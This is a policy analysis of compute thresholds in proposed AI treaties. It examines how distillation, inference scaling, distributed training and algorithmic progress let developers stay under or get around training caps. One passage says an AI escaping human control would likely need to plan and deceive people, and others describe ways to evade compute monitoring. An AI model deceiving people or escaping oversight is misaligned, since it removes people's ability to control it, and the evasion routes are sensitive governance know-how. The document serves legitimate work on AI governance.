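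Epoch AI thinks that data limits progress in this field more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Few of the tools have any protection against misuse. About 95% of the frontier language models in the database have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that rated 13 of 57 state-of-the-art AI biological tools "Red", its category of high concern. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. Another 15 tools were rated "Amber", which means they need case-by-case follow-up.

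A lower threshold for biology, such as the 10²³ operations in the US executive order, only partly solves the problem. Hooker points out that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded this threshold by a factor of six but did not look clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Compute use also depends on a tool's design. Leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as more specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

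In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues for separate rules for biological tools. Compute predicts what chatbots can do, Halstead writes, but it's an open question whether it predicts what biological tools can do. Governments could regularly review the scientific literature for tools with dangerous abilities and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Screening applies to anyone who orders synthetic DNA, whatever software they used, but future tools might design pathogens that don't resemble anything on a screening list.

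Separate rules for narrow tools are a reasonable answer to this objection, but they lose much of the appeal of compute limits. Someone has to judge each tool by what it can do. Most of the developers are universities, which are spread over many countries and need too few chips for an inspector to notice.

### Why not lower the threshold?

An agreement could try to catch dangerous small models by setting its compute threshold very low. *Small models, big threats* (2026) tested this idea by comparing the compute needed for harmful campaigns with the compute used for ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and recognising objects for self-driving cars. The two overlapped so much that a threshold low enough to stop the harmful uses would disrupt many of the ordinary ones. For example, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with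 the compute of one academic experiment.

High thresholds also catch harmless models. Hooker notes that each language a model serves requires extra compute, so a threshold may penalise developers for including smaller languages. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Few of them are likely to be among the most capable models then.

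David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar objection on 30 November 2026 to a proposed US safety threshold of 10²⁵, warning that it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes. That threshold would be about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models. MIRI's ban would start at a thousandth, so it would cover far more harmless work. The ban's supporters accept this in exchange for a safety margin. Drafters who want to restrict less harmless work can exempt particular uses or, as in the conditional AI safety treaty, let models that pass an audit go ahead.

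### Distillation

Models that learn from a stronger one can be much more capable than is typical for their training compute. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as one reason some companies seem so efficient. Microsoft, for example, appears to get sixty times as much from its compute as small developers do, and its Phi models were trained largely on text generated by other models. The calculation uses only each model's own parameters and training tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

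The problem is most serious when an agreement takes effect after powerful models already exist. A developer could then start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1% is about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the limit of 10²³ that MIRI's draft sets for post-training. Someone could therefore take a public model of that size and legally train it on a stronger model's answers.

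Counting the teacher's compute would close part of this gap, though not for teachers that an agreement exempts. A student model usually doesn't surpass its teacher at the skills it copies, so distillation alone spreads existing abilities to more people without raising the highest level anyone has reached. That defeats an agreement meant to keep dangerous knowledge away from criminals, but it does less damage to one meant to prevent superintelligence, provided that no dangerous teacher exists when the cap takes effect.

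### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning at first gave developers large improvements for very little compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For a base model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 10²³ operations, the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft. The draft would therefore have allowed roughly the amount of reinforcement learning that turned ordinary chatbots into reasoning models.

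Ord thinks developers could use reinforcement learning to improve models greatly with little extra total compute only once. On OpenAI's published charts, raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. That increase was feasible only because developers had started from almost nothing. By July 2025, xAI appeared to be using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on its Grok 4 model. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

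If Ord is right, a cap that counts all training should become more accurate as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the total. Ord made the estimate in November 2025 and assumed that reinforcement learning methods would stay about as inefficient as they were then. A better method could start another period in which capabilities improve with little extra compute.

A cap on pretraining alone would do much worse. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned such a limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

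### Longer inference

Inference creates a larger gap. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best, and no training cap counts the compute this uses. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews existing compute thresholds, found that none attaches any duty to inference.

Ord gives a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

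effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponent for equivalent pretraining is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) rounds this to 10²⁷. The underlying research suggests that ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pretraining, so the result could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

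Defenders of training caps reply that so much inference needs a large cluster, which inspectors can find. But the size of the cluster needed depends on how many answers someone wants. The table is based on a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁴ operations, with ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, and each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That speed is optimistic for inference, so real times would be longer.

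| Inference per answer | Performs like a model trained with | Time for one answer on one H100 | H100s needed for a million answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 10²⁴ | 0.35 seconds | 4 |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 35 seconds | 400 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 minutes | 4,000 |
| 10,000 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1 hour | 40,000 |

The reply holds for a company serving the public or a laboratory running a huge number of AI researchers, but not for someone who needs only a few very good answers. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could produce about 400 answers a day even if each used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ord makes the same point about chemical and biological weapons, where a malicious user may need help with only a few tasks.

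Extra inference compute helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many models stop improving long before they reach 10,000 times the usual amount. But developers are getting better at using it. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Ord would still keep compute thresholds, because models trained with more compute also benefit from longer inference and will probably remain the most capable. This is a good defence of a law that tries to identify the leading models. It does little to justify a ban, where the question is what a model below the threshold can do with plenty of inference.

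The drafters of a ban could allow for inference when they set the training cap. If they thought models equivalent to 10²⁶ training operations were dangerous, and expected people to use up to 1,000 times the usual inference, the formula would put the cap at about 8 × 10²³. For laws, Ord instead suggests a lower threshold for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and would blur the line between regulated and unregulated models.

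Developers can also combine inference with distillation. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the improved answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. In this kind of loop, the student does surpass its original teacher. In 2025, Ord considered it unclear whether the method would work for language models. A treaty would have to add up the compute from all the rounds.

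### Which dangers compute tracks

Compute is most useful for judging the risk that an AI will escape human control. To escape, an AI would probably need to plan, deceive people and act competently in many fields, and broad ability of this kind is what large training runs have most reliably produced. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how likely they are to misbehave.

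**Automated AI research** also depends on broad ability, so a training cap should hold it back somewhat. But much of the work is programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning and longer inference help most, so a model below the cap might become good enough to do it. Replacing a large research staff would still take many copies of the model and many experiments, which only a limit on chips would restrain.

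**Cyberattacks.** Training compute is a weaker guide to hacking ability. An attacker can test whether a break-in method works and keep trying, and may need to succeed only once, which suits a small model using a lot of inference. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet also suggests that a larger model isn't necessarily better at programming. A very low training cap would probably still make attacks harder, but it would protect less against them than against loss of control.

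**Biological weapons.** Training compute is a better indicator of the risk from general chatbots than of the risk from specialised design tools, for which it indicates almost nothing. Helping a novice takes wide scientific knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues found a stable ceiling on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge. Distillation can still put that knowledge into a model trained with less compute. Halstead noted in 2024 that novices were unlikely to use design tools successfully without scientific and programming skills. A capable general model could supply those skills, so a cap on general models may also reduce some of the risk from design tools that it doesn't cover.

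**Fake content and fraud.** Training caps hardly touch these, since small models that anyone can download already write convincing text.

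## Measuring how fast a fixed compute limit loses force

When an agreement takes effect, its training threshold may meet both conditions that MIRI's Peter Barnett sets in *The Closing Window*. A few years later, it may fail them even if nobody breaks the rules. Advanced models may no longer need large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold may have become dangerous.

Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Once a dangerous capability needs less compute than the threshold allows, a developer can legally train a model with that capability, even on a monitored cluster. If the compute requirement keeps falling, the run eventually fits on a cluster too small to monitor. Barnett thinks control of compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough for the training, and classes this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse.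 Cheaper chips and distributed training weaken only the first condition. They make it easier to train a model undetected, but don't reduce the number of operations the training needs.

### Cheaper chips

The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year, according to an Epoch AI figure used in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). If the trend continues, the price of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored will fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $135,000 in 2030 and $36,000 in 2035. Far more people could then afford one.

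Chips are also spreading to more places. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that smuggled chips leave few records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile hardware. Even a verifier that traced 99% of the world's chips could miss enough for a large training run.

Byrnes gives an example of how savings on hardware and software combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small project, nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, more efficient use of the hardware 2.5× and better data 8×.

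Only the algorithms and the data reduced the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40. A compute threshold set in 2019 to keep people from reaching GPT-2's level would therefore have weakened by a factor of about 1.7 a year, while the cost of reaching that level fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Byrnes didn't check the breakdown in detail, but it shows why a drafter has to follow prices as well as operations, since the price determines how many people can afford to break the rule.

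### Distributed training

A compute threshold is easier to enforce if a large training run needs a large building, but distributed training makes this less necessary. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer could split a run among several cloud companies, which would struggle to notice unless they shared information.

Leading laboratories keep improving distributed training for commercial reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres that needs less bandwidth and is more resilient to hardware failures.

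Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a more radical version, in which thousands of small data centres or individuals pool their chips over the internet. The largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs at the time. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training at that scale is technically feasible, but doubts that organisers could gather enough hardware to reach the frontier this decade.

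For a low cap, though, a run's distance from the cap matters more than its distance from the frontier. The largest of these runs was already within a factor of two of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculates that a network matching the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days.

A network that recruits volunteers in public is easy to find, but a developer who owns all the hardware and hides it is harder to detect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such evasion and found that runs above 10²⁴ operations would be feasible on clusters below MIRI's registration limit. But a run spread over many sites needs more compute to produce an equally good model.

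### Estimates of algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need to know how much compute many models used, how capable they were and when they came out. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the existing estimates in 2026 and describes two ways of making them. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. The other is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and date to all the models at once. The second method uses more of the data, but gives a misleading answer if the equation has the wrong form.

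The best-known estimate used the second method. In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. After they updated the data, the 95% interval ran from 1.5× to 64×.

Aaron Scher of MIRI used the first method in December 2025 and got much higher figures. For each of about a dozen capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached it with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. After considering other evidence, Scher guesses that it falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

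Ho's best guess in 2026, counting both pretraining and post-training, was 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho adds that the numbers might change from day to day.

These rates translate directly into the lifetime of a limit:

years until the limit stops blocking a capability = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(annual reduction factor)

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today and to MIRI's thresholds for banning training runs (10²⁴) and requiring approval (10²²).

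| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's 80% interval | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16× | Scher's median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's 80% interval | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

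A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could perform 10²² operations in less than ten months. So by Ho's best guess, four years from now one chip could achieve a capability that takes a huge data centre today. Ho's 80% interval is wide enough that a limit with a hundredfold margin might need revising after fourteen months or might last more than six years.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 3× and 60× exists because the estimates measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers could get with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is often faster because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities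 while using 3% of the compute.

The right rate for a treaty therefore depends on when it takes effect. If a dangerous model already exists, others can learn from it, and something like Scher's rate applies. If the cap prevents anyone from building such a model in the first place, the frontier rate looks more relevant. An agreement that came a year too late could have to deal with the model itself and with a compute limit that erodes several times faster.

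Researchers also disagree about the role of better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that it accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen for the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning, though that too depended partly on data.

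In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument by training small models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. When they measured the two together, the compute needed fell only 1.57-fold a year.

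Patel and Han give several reasons why this is below Ho and colleagues' 3×. For example, some innovations help only at larger sizes, and the experiments left out synthetic data and new sources of text. The gains from data may also shrink in larger models. A small model can't learn much, so its developers have to choose the text carefully, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger, lower-quality collection.

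The estimates also differ in how they treat post-training. Most leave it out because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Anthropic has suggested, without giving its reasoning, that post-training improvements are equivalent to 3× more compute a year. Multiplying that by 3× for pretraining gives 9×, close to Ho's best guess. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models improved by about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute, partly because they spent longer on inference.

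Small samples add to these problems. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold a year. One of Scher's trend lines falls 30,000-fold a year. Taking the median reduces the influence of such outliers, but each line still depends on a handful of models. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests, which would exaggerate progress, though Ho suspects only slightly.

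Fitting an equation, as Ho and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem, because they assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort their result in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than they estimated. The assumption is certainly wrong, because Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models from the same company and period.

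Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because it is consistent with the results of different methods and with individual cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Ho calculates that comparisons of this kind imply a saving of 2× to 5× a year.

### Gains that appear only in large models

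If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs don't look that different.

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of such large gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a small, modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much compute each improvement had saved. Most had saved very little. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding published estimates for others brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

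The improvements also overlapped. The separate savings from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.4×, but a model with all four changes gained only 1.3×.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, over a range of training sizes. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶.

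The advantage grows because the two designs follow different power laws. Some loss remains however long a model trains, because text is never fully predictable. In the paper's revised fits, the rest of the loss falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the Transformer and C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the amount of compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

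Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

In their original figures, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2 × 10²³ operations and found a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. Two changes produced nearly all of it. Switching to the Transformer gave a gain of 846×, and a later correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data gave a further gain of almost 10×. Much of the progress that had seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may have come from the Transformer, invented in 2017, whose advantage grew as companies bought more chips.

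The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. If developers keep training the same kind of modern Transformer with more and more compute, its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't improve relative to a simpler Transformer. A treaty drafter who assumes that the compute requirement will keep falling threefold a year may therefore be projecting a gain over an obsolete technology.

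### What this means for a cap

If most past efficiency gains came from growth in compute, a cap that stops that growth should also stop many of the gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the original figures to estimate progress at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency would have improved 155× instead of 21,400×, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. At the slower pace, the compute needed for a given capability would take about seven years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations, compared with about four years at the faster pace.

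Even the slower pace may overestimate future progress, because nearly all of the 155× came from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't repeat. At Patel and Han's 1.57× a year, a hundredfold saving would take ten years instead of seven. Byrnes guesses that the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, improvements to those algorithms alone would take more than 17 years to produce a hundredfold saving. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates suggested, with less need for restrictions on research.

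However, MIRI's cap would allow models that are large by the standards of these experiments. A run at its limit of 10²⁴ operations is a million times larger than the one in Forethought's comparison, and five times larger than the size to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Developers working at the limit would already have almost all the benefits that today's methods bring to large models, and would miss only the further gains that appear above 10²⁴.

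None of these estimates measures how quickly developers can improve models while training compute stays at 10²⁴, which is what drafters need to know. The closest evidence may be Zhang and colleagues' ceiling on test scores, which barely moved between generations of models on most tests. Based on Mertens and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain in efficiency would have raised the ceiling much more. Efficiency therefore seems to improve by less than 10× a year for general knowledge, though perhaps not for mathematics.

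Progress at a fixed size might also come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small improvements followed by larger transitions. If another discovery cut the compute needed by a factor of 846, a capability that had required 10²⁶ FLOP would require only about 10²³ once developers learned to use the discovery. A treaty that lowered its cap by a fixed amount each year would be too strict before such a discovery and far too loose afterwards.

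### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments behind the 21,400× figure used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷. Ho objects to extending the result over five orders of magnitude because the relationship between gains and size might change with size.

Small errors in the slopes change the result greatly over that distance. In their revised analysis, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain by 2023 at 3,360×, about half their original figure of 6,930×. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger changes the result to 485× or 35,860× if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Without that condition, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. The Transformer's growing advantage is well supported within the range they tested, but its size in a frontier model is mostly guesswork.

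The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. In the other direction, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, increasing with compute. If those studies are right, even more of the past progress depended on size.

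Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data or post-training, which is the most serious gap for a treaty. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than size does. A cap on training compute wouldn't prevent that kind of progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models too, but admits nobody has shown this conclusively.

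### If AI does the research

All these rates come from a period when people did most AI research. Future rates could be higher, even under a cap, if the agreement allows existing models to keep running and those models are good enough to help automate the research. Improving datasets may be especially easy to automate. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could train models on different data and keep whatever works best.

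Ho expects a shortage of compute to slow automated research, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and finding out takes big experiments. Ho still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations would then need only 10²¹, which a single H100 could perform in about a month.

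## Keeping the limit effective as algorithms improve

Drafters can plan to lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, or they can try to slow research on algorithms. They will need to do less of either if the limit itself already slows that research, which it may because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### Does a compute cap slow research by itself?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2.

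Both limits are much stricter than those in the draft treaties. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and they ran on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. MIRI's draft would let anyone do a training run with 250 times as much compute as all those experiments combined without permission, on an unmonitored cluster with twice as many H100s as Barnett's hypothetical limit allows.

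Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop. Many innovations of this kind are faster ways to do the same calculation. They don't reduce the number of operations a model needs, but they let a small cluster finish those operations sooner. Some need a lot of hardware to test. The experiments for ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

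Barnett's figures understate the compute used to develop the innovations because they leave out failed experiments, work inside companies that don't publish, and later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. Researchers with less compute, though, would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The compute behind new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research. But some of the growth may only mean that researchers use whatever chips they have. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

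Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each innovation helps at different model sizes. Some, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, help small and large models about equally. Others, including the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, help mainly in large models. In experiments with small language models of two sizes, the first group of innovations together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5×. The second group made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones.

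Sanderson and colleagues correctly conclude that restrictions on hardware can't prevent all progress. But a 3.5-fold saving in compute is modest for innovations chosen from a decade of research. It equals about fourteen months of progress at the commonly cited rate of threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found an even smaller combined gain in their own small models.

The two studies are compatible. Under a cap, researchers could still invent a great deal, but they couldn't train models large enough to get the full benefit of many inventions. Forethought bases its case for hard caps on this. But anyone who later broke the cap could exploit the kind of software overhang that Lifland warns about.

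*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a more optimistic model, in which progress depends on the compute available for experiments and not on the number of researchers. In a simple version, A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is experimental compute, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E × A^(−β). If β is positive and E stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. The paper acknowledges that the model is accurate only if compute is the main constraint, which is the point in dispute. Even if compute is the main constraint, a cap on the size of a single training run might barely change E, because E is the total compute for all experiments.

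### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest remedy is for the treaty to lower the compute threshold on a set schedule. The parties then don't have to agree on a new number each year, and companies can plan ahead.

The difficulty is that the limit on unmonitored clusters has to fall too. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a capability falls to a third each year, verifiers have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same level of assurance. The table starts from MIRI's two limits and reduces them each year by either 3×, the rate MIRI's draft uses, or 10×, Ho's best guess.

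| Years after the start | Training cap, falling 3× a year | Largest unmonitored cluster | Training cap, falling 10× a year | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 H100s | 10²³ | 1.6 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 H100s | 10²² | 0.16 of an H100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 of an H100 | 10²¹ | 0.016 of an H100 |

If algorithms improve 3× a year, a schedule that keeps pace lowers the cluster limit below a single chip after about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary consumer hardware, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. At the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured, this would happen after about six years. A schedule can keep a treaty effective for a few more years, but it can't keep up with rapid progress indefinitely.

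A schedule also has to assume how fast algorithms will improve under a cap, which nobody has measured. If the assumed rate is too low, governments may trust a limit that no longer protects them.

### Letting a technical body change it

A technical body can respond to what researchers discover. In MIRI's draft, the body's head can act alone in an emergency to change training thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of banned research. Speed matters because if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three in six months.

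But either the United States or China could prevent a change from lasting more than thirty days. A government whose companies had just learned to train better models below the old limit would have a good reason to block a lower one. Drafters could reduce this problem by combining the two remedies, so that the threshold would fall on schedule unless the council agreed to hold it. A veto would then preserve the reduction instead of blocking it.

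The European Union has a slower procedure. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the Act's compute thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

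The Commission can amend its 10²⁵ threshold, but as of April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so. The think tank ICFG proposes adding a higher tier for models that pose "severe systemic risk". This would avoid an argument about the existing threshold, but more and more ordinary models would be subject to it.

### Tying it to the largest models

A threshold can also rise automatically if the law ties it to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This suits a law meant to identify the leading developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a relative threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, while a fixed one would cover more every year.

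Tying the limit to the largest training run doesn't work for a ban. If nobody may train a larger model, the limit stays the same however much algorithms improve. If somebody breaks the ban, or a country outside the treaty trains something bigger, the limit rises for everyone. Drafters could instead tie the limit to the compute needed to match a particular existing model. That figure would fall as algorithms improved, but someone would have to work it out because it isn't in any company's records.

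### Capping compute for experiments

An agreement could restrict all the compute a laboratory uses for research, as well as the size of its training runs. Barnett describes two versions. In one, each developer gets a budget of operations, such as 10²¹ a month, which a central cloud service allocates or the chips enforce. In the other, nobody may own more than a certain amount of hardware, such as five H100s.

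A budget of 10²¹ operations a month is about what one H100 performs at 40% of its rated speed. Limits this tight would affect university departments as well as AI companies, and inspectors couldn't find most of the people who broke them. Researchers could also divide a project among several laboratories, each within its own budget, and share the results.

Looser limits are easier to enforce but may achieve little. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting capabilities work to 5% of a company's compute, which would still let a company with a million H100s use about 50,000 of them. That is thousands of times more compute than half of the innovations Barnett studied required. The limit would still slow the testing of new ideas in large models, which is an expensive part of the work.

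Barnett thinks strict caps could also steer researchers, by making compute scarce, towards innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small models. Such innovations weaken a training threshold fastest.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft therefore restricts the research itself. Scher and colleagues concede that this is controversial and usually a bad idea, but they don't think the agreement would last without it. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A training cap would also offer little protection if somebody developed a different kind of AI that needs far less compute than today's models.

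The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, distributed training that would work outside monitored sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, and inspectors would monitor the controlled activities. Governments could not fund, publish or teach banned research, or allow anyone in their territory to carry it out.

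Such secrecy has precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. But it is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Machine learning would be harder to keep secret, because companies and universities around the world already know most of it.

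### How inspectors would verify a research ban

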